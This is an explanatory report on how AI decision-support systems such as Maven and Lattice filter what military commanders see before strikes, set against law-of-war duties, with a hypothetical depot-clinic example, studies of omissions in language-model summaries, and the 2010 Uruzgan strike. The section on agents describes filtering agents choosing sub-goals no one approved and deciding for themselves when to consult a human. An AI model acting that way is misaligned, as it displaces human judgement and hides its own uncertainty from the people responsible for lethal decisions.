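# Information filtering in military AI systems and what commanders must know under the law of war

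## How information reaches a commander and what the law of war asks

Armed forces gather far more information about an adversary than any person can read, from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. People or software must select the small part that reaches the commander, meaning the person who approves, cancels or suspends an attack. Each step that withholds, merges or shortens items is a filter. Staff officers and analysts did nearly all of this work until the late 2010s, but AI now does a growing share. This matters legally because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, obliges the people who plan and decide on attacks to check certain facts first.

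### One strike, from sensor to decision

Suppose a drone films trucks unloading crates at a warehouse on the edge of a town. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US targeting manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides the work that follows into six phases, which often overlap. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank possible targets, staff work out which weapons would suit, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the strike, and staff assess the result.

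The objectives already limit what anyone will know. If the aim is to cut off the adversary's ammunition, the staff point sensors at places like the warehouse and leave other places unwatched. They have little choice because, as the Joint Chiefs note, requests for collection have generally exceeded the supply of aircraft and sensors.

Analysts then open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds intelligence on the site along with planning and legal information. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misread the building, or that it serves civilians as well as soldiers, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to "vet" the target. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because it would overload the agencies. A board or similar body must, however, validate the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war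 and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire). The staff also check the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. The list's accuracy depends on how recently it was updated.

Specialists then calculate what weapons it would take to destroy the warehouse, and trained staff estimate the damage to whatever is around it, so that the commander can weigh the likely civilian harm. A military lawyer, called a staff judge advocate in the US, must be available throughout, and commanders at every level should consult that lawyer.

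The folder is long by this point, so targeting staff condense it into a "target brief". Planners build a briefing on the whole plan, and the senior commander normally hears a summary of that, with the warehouse as one entry on a ranked list to approve, reject or amend. Suppose a clinic opened in the east wing last month. Even before any computer filters the information, the commander will learn of the clinic only if someone points a sensor there or files a report, an analyst notices and records it, a targeting officer keeps it in the brief, and a planner keeps it in the summary.

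Checks continue after a target is approved. The unit that will strike follows its own sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and confirms the target's location and identity again. Intelligence can turn out to be wrong at a late stage, and if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike. That duty protects the clinic only if someone with the power to stop the strike learns about the clinic in time. Time is shortest in what the US military calls dynamic targeting, which is usually directed at targets that turn up within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general diligence in dynamic targeting but accept that staff may know the target in less detail.

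### The filter a commander signs

To guide how staff condense information, US commanders issue "commander's critical information requirements", roughly a list of what the commander must know to decide in time. The Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a best-practice paper from the Pentagon's joint training staff, divides the list into questions about the adversary and the environment and questions about one's own forces. Staff tie many of the questions to a decision, in the form "if these conditions hold, consider this action". The list then guides how scarce sensors and analysts are used, and it determines what information goes up to the commander and how fast.

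Filtering is partly meant to keep unimportant information from reaching the commander. The J7 warns that the volume of information can camouflage what matters, and it quotes a senior officer on learning what is "just noise to disregard". Headquarters also write "wake-up criteria", tables of who hears about which event outside the scheduled briefings. In one sample table, five senior posts, including the commander, hear at once of a violation of the law of war, while only one hears of a minor firefight. A sample list of incident reports puts the death of a coalition soldier in the top category, "flash", and the death of a local civilian through coalition action one step lower, under "immediate". The ranking is debatable, but it is written down, so a commander who disagrees with it can quickly change it.

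These requirements filter information for a commander, who directs their drafting and is responsible for the result. Under the Army's planning manual, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making*, each requirement comes from one commander, for one operation, and applies only to that commander. In practice, according to the J7, the intelligence staff propose the questions about the adversary, the planners propose those about friendly forces, and the commander approves both.

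Such lists also have weaknesses unrelated to software. They become outdated. The Army article describes a division that assessed its operation every day but didn't deliberately revisit the assumptions behind its plan until its leaders ordered a review of part of the list midway through the rotation. The lists also serve only decisions that somebody foresaw, and the J7 concedes that staff at higher headquarters can't predict every decision a commander will face. Unless somebody thought to ask about changes in civilian use, information about the clinic in the east wing won't match any question on the list.

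### AI decision-support systems

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to collect, sort or analyse data for a human who makes the decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, give a fuller description from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On their account such a system performs six functions:

- it takes in data of all kinds and organises them into one body of knowledge;
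- it generates information tailored to each user;
- it lets users build their own displays and reports;
- it automates some of the steps that carry out a decision;
- it shares the common body of knowledge with others;
- it connects directly to existing systems, so that nobody has to retype anything.

Most of the filtering happens when the system tailors information to each user. From the same data, an air defender gets a report of approaching aircraft and the units able to intercept them, a logistics planner gets a list of units about to run short of ammunition, and a regional commander gets a report of unusual adversary behaviour. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are broadly systems of this kind, though they differ considerably.

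A decision-support system hands its output to a person, so it is not an autonomous weapon, which can attack a target by itself once someone has switched it on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators activated that mode. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, from 2023, requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps leading to them.

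The boundary between recommending a strike and executing it can look thin on a screen. In Pentagon demonstrations of the system described below, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, and orders the strike, all in one interface. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objects to this closeness of recommendation and execution. A human still gives the order, but for a study of filtering, the problem arises earlier, in the information that person receives before deciding.

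### Maven and its scale

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. A former head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a figure from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Before the software, much of the footage was not filtered at all because nobody opened it, and any fair comparison has to start from that fact.

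Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms in Somalia flickered on and off and marked everything in view, so analysts soon stopped using them. The team then had to make design choices such as whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, since a blob might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted, and some of the doubters changed their minds.

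Today the system combines its feeds on one map, where computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and on more since. The Pentagon has also added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which let users question the data in plain English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before that addition and 5,000 after it, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). CSIS gives the same fivefold gain and traces it to an unnamed official in Manson's book. GZERO's numbers also come from Manson, so the two sources are not independent. The figures measure how many targets the system can process, not how many were struck or correctly identified. At 5,000 a day, the people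 who share the checking would together have a new target about every 17 seconds around the clock.

Few people may be involved in targeting when a military uses a system like Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

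Maven is also becoming permanent. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a "program of record", a formal acquisition programme with stable funding. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives a deadline of the end of September 2026. Every US regional and functional command now uses the system, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its extension to logistics, supply and budgets. Janes reported that NATO bought a version in March 2025. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

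In March 2026, Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI was helping with the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Hawkins said the AI produces "points of interest" and does not make targeting decisions. He would not name the tools, but Manson's unnamed sources named Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that the tools help leaders "cut through the noise".

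If this is accurate, software filters what reaches the analysts as well as what reaches the commander. Analysts can reject a false alarm when they verify a point of interest, but it is much harder for them to notice something the software never passed on. "Noise" also now includes whatever a set of models ranked low, in addition to what a commander's approved list leaves out, and nobody in the headquarters may have written down the reasons for those rankings.

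### What the law asks

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though the Joint Chiefs' manual contains versions of the same three basic rules.

Under the rule of **distinction**, attackers must tell military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at military objectives. A school is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target while enemy forces use it and may stop being one when they leave.

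The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test concerns what the attacker could expect before the attack, so it depends on the information used to estimate the harm and the advantage.

**Precautions.** Attackers must take feasible precautions to verify the target and spare civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Attackers must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

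All three depend on facts about the target and its surroundings, and a filter can drop any of those facts without the commander seeing that something is missing. After a US strike hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. The same question arises wherever software screens what a commander sees. If the system held a fact that would have stopped the attack but never showed it to the commander, has the commander still done what the law requires? And what would anyone need to know about the filter before trusting it to pass on such facts?

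## How an AI filter decides what an operator sees

A filter withholds, merges or shortens information on its way to a person's display. A step in the system is a filter if two different sets of incoming data could produce the same screen, because the operator (the analyst or targeting officer at the screen) then can't tell from the display which set came in. For example, the system has a filter if a warehouse with a clinic in its east wing could look the same on screen as a warehouse without one.

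### Filtering, highlighting and recommending

Software that only highlights isn't a filter by this test. If it turns ten of 500 map symbols red, the operator can still look at the other 490. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the same distinction. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function a little or a lot. In acquisition, a low level of automation moves the sensors around, a middle level sorts incoming items or highlights some of them, and a higher level filters, which may remove raw data that sorting and highlighting would leave visible.

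The line blurs when there is more data than an operator has time to read. A sorted list of 5,000 items leaves nothing out, but if the operator has time for only fifty, the rest are in effect filtered out. An item behind a click is also hidden until someone clicks. The 2000 model classes merging and summarising as analysis because they combine several inputs into one, but they are also filters, since the separate inputs no longer appear.

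Recommending an action ("strike this hall with that aircraft") is a separate function, and a system can filter heavily while recommending very little. Central Command's assurance that its AI makes no targeting decisions covers the choice of actions, but not how much of the acquiring and analysing of information the software does. A recommendation can also hide options. On the ten-level scale that Parasuraman and colleagues include, a computer may offer every alternative, narrow them to a few, or suggest only one.

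### Eight places to lose a clinic

An invented example shows where facts drop out. Suppose the warehouse is Hall 3 of a military depot with four halls. All four stored ammunition until two weeks ago, when a charity opened a clinic in Hall 3. Four weak signals of the change exist:

- ambulances come and go;
- the charity has e-mailed its coordinates to a military liaison office;
- a passing drone recorded a 40-second clip of two people carrying a stretcher to the door;
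- a satellite image shows a new entrance with a ramp where there used to be a blank wall.

No single signal proves much. Together they would make most people stop and check before approving a strike.

Some details below come from Lattice, a real system that the US company Anduril builds to connect sensors, drones and weapons through one shared display. The depot and its numbers are made up.

**Ingestion.** A fact may never enter the system, depending on which sources are connected, where the sensors point, and what sorting the sensors do themselves. According to Anduril's *Principles*, the company's first Sentry surveillance towers ran computer vision on the tower and triaged suspected threats without a human operator. That makes sense where bandwidth is scarce, but the server can't recover data that the tower doesn't send. At the depot, the liaison office's mailbox isn't connected to the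 system. A clerk types in the coordinates under the charity's name, but the charity's letter, which mentions twenty beds, is never entered.

Data that enters the system must be converted to a standard form, and the set of labels limits what that form can express. In Lattice, the basic record is an "entity", which an older version of Anduril's *Entities overview* calls the "canonical representation of all objects" in the shared picture. The current *Entities overview* lists the types for which Lattice draws a specific icon. They include bombers, bicycles, birds, bridges and surface-to-air missile sites, but no hospital, clinic, school or ambulance. Lattice can still store such information, since a developer can enter "ambulance" as a type or draw a zone around a building, but the ambulance would appear under a generic land symbol.

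The depot's traffic camera has a cruder label set of cars, buses and trucks. It records 31 ambulance visits as 31 trucks.

Conversion also determines how long the system keeps a fact. A Lattice entity expires within 30 days unless a developer marks it as permanent, and the sample record for an aircraft expires after five minutes. Lattice detects updates by checking the source's timestamp, not by comparing the full contents, so it won't register a correction that carries the old timestamp. After a restart, Lattice doesn't restore an entity that nobody has republished in the previous five minutes, even a permanent one. These rules suit moving aircraft, which sensors report repeatedly, better than a change in a building's use, which one person may report only once. The U.S. Army is establishing a common data layer, informed by ten months of training events with teams led by Anduril and Lockheed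 Martin, and labels and lifetimes may also become harder to change as more units share them.

In the detection step, a classifier gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the software keeps the labels that score above a threshold. In the drone clip, "person" scores 0.93 and "stretcher" scores 0.35. With the threshold at 0.6, the software records only two persons at Hall 3. A threshold below 0.35 would have kept the stretcher but caused more false alarms. The record omits rejected labels and their scores, so no one reading it can tell whether "stretcher" scored 0.35 or zero.

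When two records might describe the same object, a similarity rule determines whether to merge them, usually based on distance, time and type. Lattice has a fusion engine that correlates tracks from different sources in this way. If the records disagree, another rule determines which value to keep. The depot's system merges any two records less than 100 metres apart, and the charity's point is 40 metres from the depot's. The merged record keeps the type "ammunition storage" because the military source has the higher confidence rating. The charity's record was the only explicit statement that a charity works in Hall 3, but the merged record keeps the charity's name only as an alias for the target.

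**Ranking.** Image-comparison software detects the new entrance and outputs "new opening, Hall 3". The ranking software then places that report in a list according to what it was built to maximise. Suppose it was trained on which items analysts opened in the past, and those analysts were looking for missile launchers. The report of a new door then ranks 340th, and it doesn't appear on the operator's screen, which shows only the top fifty items.

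**Summarising.** A language model then writes the daily entry on the depot. The prompt, the length limit and the choice of input determine what it keeps. It receives the top fifty items and an instruction to describe changes in military activity in under thirty words. It writes: "Truck traffic at the depot has risen over the past two weeks. Personnel present at Hall 3." The summary is faithful to its input, but the ambulances and stretcher-bearers appear only as "truck traffic" and "personnel". Without the details that identified them as medical, they look like evidence of a busy ammunition depot, which is worse than omitting them.

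The display's zoom level and default layers control what the map shows. At the scale the operator uses, the four halls appear as a single symbol, and the charity's name appears only if someone opens the record and scrolls to the aliases.

The last step, escalation, is a rule about what goes up to the commander. This headquarters escalates any site that scores 0.7 or higher as "possibly protected". Hall 3 has no score because no step combined the four signals, so the operator has nothing to pass on.

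A reviewer would probably approve any one of these settings, but the losses compound across the chain, so testing one component reveals little about the whole. The chain's recall (the share of all relevant items that gets through) is the product of the recall at each step. If each of eight steps passes 95% of the relevant items that reach it, the chain passes about 66% (0.95^8). When facts matter only in combination, the operator is even less likely to receive all of them. If four signals each have a 66% chance of arriving, and the losses are independent, all four reach the operator about 19% of the time.

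### Rules, trained models and agents

Three kinds of software can do this filtering. The simplest is a fixed rule written in advance, such as "alert when a vehicle crosses the perimeter" or the depot's 100-metre merging rule. Anyone with access can read the rules and add new ones. For example, the rule "never merge a record from a humanitarian source into a military one" would have preserved the charity's coordinates. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, a weakness it shares with a commander's written list of information requirements.

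Trained classifiers and rankers learn from examples, so they can recognise a stretcher without anyone having described one in code. Their behaviour depends on the training data, the objective and the threshold. Nobody can tell from a model's parameters why it gave a particular score. Testing is fairly straightforward, though, because a fixed model gives the same clip the same score each time, and testers can run thousands of labelled clips and count the misses. Training data for the later steps is harder to find. Davidovic (2026) notes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a developer could in principle train a ranker on what commanders flagged as important, but doubts that enough clean, standardised data exists.

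The third kind is an agent built on a large language model, which is a filtering agent when it selects which data to seek, rely on, show or leave out. Lattice is probably not an example. Davidovic found no public evidence that a language model runs at its core, and takes it to be a structured pipeline of the older sort. Anduril, as quoted by Davidovic, says Lattice works by "classifying, evaluating, and prioritizing data" so that the right people get it over limited bandwidth. It can also suggest sending a drone when confidence is low, and can pass orders to connected weapons. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does call for agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, also announced a $100 million prize for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for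 autonomous vehicles.

Davidovic sketches how an agent would do data fusion, which combines many sensors' reports into one picture. In the central **orchestration layer**, a language model runs a loop. It reads the operator's goal and the current situation, plans some steps, calls a tool (such as a database search or a command to a sensor), examines the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. It also delegates to modules that normalise, filter or interpret data, and sends them a description of the situation in ordinary words, for example that the trucks being tracked are in an off-grid area. With that context, a module could work out that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph belong to one vehicle, without a special rule for that pair of sensors. The description also acts as a filter setting, because if it calls a site an ammunition depot, every module that receives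 it will interpret its data on that assumption.

The agent also chooses its own **sub-goals**. If it is told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might set itself surveillance, threat identification and interception tasks, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. Each sub-goal determines which data the agent looks for next, even if no one wrote or approved that sub-goal.

An agent's memory also affects what the operator sees. The agent can log what it has observed and decided, and use the log to interpret new data. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent that marked an area as low-threat six hours earlier raises the threat level when new radar data resembles a pattern that once came before an ambush. So two operators with identical live feeds could see different screens if their agents have different histories.

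An AI filter can also decide when to ask a human. In older systems, programmers specify when the software must consult someone, such as whenever confidence falls below a set level. An agent with low confidence can instead task another sensor, or accept the lower confidence because its memory contains a similar case. Even where the code contains a rule about asking, a language model interprets what the rule requires. Davidovic concludes that such agents displace human judgement. Filtering can therefore hide the agent's uncertainty from the operator, as well as the data.

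This flexibility could help or hurt at the depot. Suppose the commander asks for an up-to-date list of where a brigade stores its ammunition. An agent with access to the mailbox could read the charity's letter, connect it with the traffic, send a drone to look at the new entrance, and report Hall 3 as a probable clinic. The rules and classifiers above couldn't have done that, because nobody had foreseen this combination of signals. But the agent could also set itself the sub-goals of counting trucks and estimating stock, retrieve from its memory that the adversary hid shells in ambulances at another site last month, and move Hall 3 to the top of the list. The outcome might depend on whether the commander's request mentioned protected sites. The agent's behavior is also harder to test, because testers would have to vary the wording of the goal, the contents of memory and the state of every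 tool, and run each case several times to account for variation in the model's output.

### How much language models leave out

Most published measurements of omission come from medicine, where doctors can compare a summary with the patient's record. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. Reviewers compared 450 transcripts with their notes, sentence by sentence. They marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as relevant but missing from the notes. Of these omissions, 286 were "major", meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment.

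The 3.45% omission rate sounds more reassuring than it should because the denominator includes every sentence spoken, relevant or not. The same count comes to 3.8 omissions per note. Doctors also omit things, and Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of four omissions per human-written note.

In the same study, the number of omissions depended heavily on the prompt. Major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to zero over one series of revisions that added style rules and stricter headings. But when the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those, there were 47 major omissions, compared with 24 under an ordinary structured prompt. Military systems also break reports into separate records before they are summarised, so that result deserves more attention than the average.

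Omission rates tend to rise as the summary gets shorter relative to its source. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, summarise five kinds of text. GPT-5 then labelled the important source sentences that were missing from the summaries.

| Source text | Source length ÷ summary length | Source sentences important but missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 1.6 | 9.3% |
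| Doctor–patient conversations | 1.8 | 11.4% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 6.7 | 48.6% |
| Multi-note hospital records | 10.0 | 61.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 12.9 | 43.5% |

The pattern isn't perfectly regular. A model assigned the labels, although the team checked a sample against clinicians' judgements. The percentages also overstate how much information a reader loses, because they are based on sentence counts and hospital records repeat information. Even so, a daily digest of thousands of military reports would involve far more compression than anything in the table.

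Newer models still omit many relevant facts. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask about a patient's history, and measured the share of facts in a clinician-checked answer that each model supplied. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 78%, and GPT 5.4 reached 72%. Stronger models have come out since. Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement about what a complete answer contains. On a subset of questions, scoring each response against the most favourable of several valid answers raised the share by 12 percentage points on average. Invented facts were rare. In a sample of 50 responses, the record supported 99.2% of the facts stated.

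The failures in that study were concentrated in the kinds of cases that would most worry a commander in the depot example. When an answer required facts from several hospital visits, recall dropped by 12 points if the model read the most recent notes and by 20 points if an agent searched the record step by step. Agentic search also reduced Claude Opus 4.7's overall recall by 8 points. One patient had two confirmed attacks of pancreatitis, followed by two admissions in which the usual blood marker was normal. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the confirmed attacks but omitted the later admissions, which might have changed a doctor's mind.

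These results don't show whether agents omit more in general, because the agents in the study could search only by keyword. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a team of cooperating agents recommending stroke treatment had a mean omission rate of 24.5%, compared with 38.5% for a single model. Recommending treatment is a different task from summarizing, but the result is a reason to expect that an agent's design affects omissions at least as much as whether the system is an agent.

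Full summaries of hospital stays show the same weakness. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) ran an omission detector on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave two doctors the ten most likely omissions from each. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. The doctors judged only these ten candidates and ten from a rival method for each summary, so they couldn't have found every omission. They also saw no decoys, so it isn't known how readily they would have confirmed a false omission.

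Omissions were common in everyday use too. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. By Lin and colleagues' count, the physicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record doesn't support. In an older test, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found omissions only slightly more often than hallucinations, in 47% and 42% of GPT-4's summaries. They judged that a single error had, on average, a low potential for harm.

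The figures are somewhat better outside medicine. In *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), a test on long documents with images, GPT-5 retained 90% of the source's individual claims, but it did worse on documents of 64,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

A summary can also state a fact without its limits. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee reported that language models summarising scientific papers often turned a finding about the people studied into a claim about people in general. At the depot, "Halls 1, 2 and 4 hold ammunition" might become "the depot holds ammunition", which is true, but the operator can no longer see that Hall 3, the one that matters, was not listed.

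Readers have trouble catching omissions because missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. A reader can check a hallucination against the source, but to find an omission they have to go back to the source and decide what the summary should have included.

Bedi and colleagues measured how well people notice important content missing from a summary. Three clinicians, working without help but with the full source text beside each summary, spent about 11 minutes on each document and found half of the missing content. At 5,000 targets a day, few operators would have 11 minutes for each, and many would never see the source.

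## What people miss when shown too much and when shown too little

A fact that survives every filtering step can still have no effect on the decision, because someone has to notice it and pass it on. In overload, a person is shown more than they can take in and overlooks facts on the display. In omission, the fact never reaches the display. Either way, the commander decides without an important fact that the armed force had. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, because the commander can truthfully say "I didn't know" in both cases.

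The case that US officials most often blame on overload predates Maven by seven years. People did all the filtering in it.

### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan soldiers were hunting insurgents around Khod, a village in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. Before dawn, US aircraft were following three vehicles on a road some miles away. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the Americans thought the convoy was a Taliban force trying to outflank them, and intercepted communications about insurgents massing for an attack seemed to confirm this. That morning the ground commander ordered a strike, and US helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles.

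Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the geographer Derek Gregory lists men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and people going to medical appointments or taking children to see relatives. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

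The people studying the drone's video were in Florida, and their observations passed through several other people to reach the commander. HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book by Andrew Cockburn, describes the first part of the route. One video analyst watched the screen while another typed up conclusions. Two "screeners", one a civilian contractor and the other a junior Air Force officer, sent those conclusions by internet chat to an intelligence coordinator, who sat with the drone's crew in Nevada. The crew spoke by radio to an air controller on the ground, and the controller spoke to the commander. Each of these people filtered the information by choosing what to repeat and how to word it.

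Nobody in the chain deleted the report about children, but it changed through a series of small rewordings. In recordings that the military later released, the coordinator told the crew that a screener had reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screener hadn't said "possible" child, and that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the pilot radioed the count to the controller, it included two "possible" children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, and the crew settled on adolescents. Shortly before the strike, the report was down to one adolescent, and the controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

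Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US investigation, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) recounts that two children had been seen near the vehicles, yet the crew led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. McHale also blamed headquarters staff. Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that command posts that were supposed to analyse the situation for the commander functioned poorly, and quotes a US admiral, Gregory Smith, faulting the crew for not reporting how ambiguous the pictures were. That ambiguity mattered as much as the children did, because a commander who hears "we can't tell who is in these vehicles" has a reason to wait. This commander had already waited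 once. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes the controller pressing for a positive identification so that aircraft could "start dropping", while the commander judged the convoy still too far off and waited. At 5:34 a.m. a gunship that had also been watching the vehicles left the area, and the ground force came to depend on the Predator.

In explaining the deaths, US Forces-Afghanistan listed failures of training, communication and decision-making, and a US Air Force statement (2010) added differences in experience. In January 2011, *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reported that Air Force and Army officials now saw information overload as an underlying cause. The crew had been watching video while taking part in dozens of instant-message and radio exchanges with analysts and troops. *Data Overload Bogging Down Military* (ClearanceJobs,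 2011) reported that the volume of data from drones and other surveillance technology had grown by 1,600% since September 2001. It also reported the military's view that the deaths were avoidable "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

Overload explains only part of this. The crew noticed the report about children and argued about it, but they treated it as doubtful while accepting weaker signs of weapons. That seems to have been more the effect of expectation than of too many messages. They believed they were watching Taliban fighters closing in on American soldiers, and that belief determined which reports they questioned. A heavy workload probably made this worse, because it takes time to work out what an unwelcome report implies, and the crew could always turn to the next message instead. But fewer messages alone wouldn't have stopped them from describing a child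 as an adolescent.

A shared software display might have helped by showing the commander the screener's original words instead of a version reworded by three or four people. It could also have buried those words at position 340 in a ranked list. Press reports on the February 2026 strike that hit an Iranian school again describe warnings that people ignored, so better displays haven't solved that problem.

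### Clicking "accept"

In Uruzgan the crew distrusted the people warning them. Someone working with AI can have the opposite problem and stop questioning what the system shows. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but gradually came round to it. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on the screen, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. Manson worries more broadly that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

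The anecdote doesn't show that he accepted anything he should have rejected. If nearly all the nominations were good, he was right to accept nearly all of them. But a reviewer who accepts everything adds no protection. If 5% of the system's nominations are wrong, 5% of the approved targets will be wrong, the same as with no reviewer, though the headquarters can still report that a human reviewed every one.

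Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt came. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both with students in a simulated flying task. Some students had an aid that prompted them when an instrument needed attention, but on a few occasions it failed to flag an event that the instruments plainly showed. Students without the aid responded to nearly all of these events, while those with it missed about four in ten.

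False information is easier to catch than missing information, just as a hallucination in a summary is easier to catch than an omission. An analyst who doubts a target can zoom in, ask for another sensor pass or call a colleague. But nothing prompts the analyst to look for a missing fact, and new target nominations keep arriving.

Operators also learn more about the false information a filter shows them than about the true information it leaves out. Suppose that over a month someone reviews 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong, and that the software has also dropped 50 facts that should have stopped an attack. A careful reviewer might catch 35 of the false nominations and learn from them what kinds of mistakes the software makes, such as confusing buses with missile launchers or performing badly in low sun. The reviewer would probably learn nothing about the 50 dropped facts unless one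 of them surfaced after a strike. Based only on errors that reached the screen, the reviewer would conclude that the software is wrong about 3.5% of the time and that its errors can be caught. Long use of a filter can therefore make an operator more confident in it without providing any evidence about what it leaves out.

### Soldiers who found the tank and missed the bomb

In a laboratory, researchers can measure what people miss because they know what they hid. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, January 1998) describes an experiment for the US Army on helmet displays that point out targets. The participants were eight Army personnel and eight civilians from the University of Illinois. Each played a scout looking for camouflaged objects, sitting in a small room with still pictures of hilly country on the walls and wearing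 glasses that simulated a helmet display.

The objects were tanks, soldiers, land mines and, on one trial in ten, a nuclear device. An arrow on the display pointed to every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a frame once the object came into view. The arrow was never wrong. No arrow pointed to the soldiers or the nuclear device. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took precedence over everything else, and they drew it in stronger contrast than the other objects. They also always placed it within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, so that it was likely to come into view during the search.

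Participants found tanks and soldiers about 98% of the time. They knew that the nuclear device was the most important object, but they found it in 72% of trials when it stood near a soldier and in only 53% when it stood near a tank that an arrow pointed to. Army personnel and civilians showed the same pattern.

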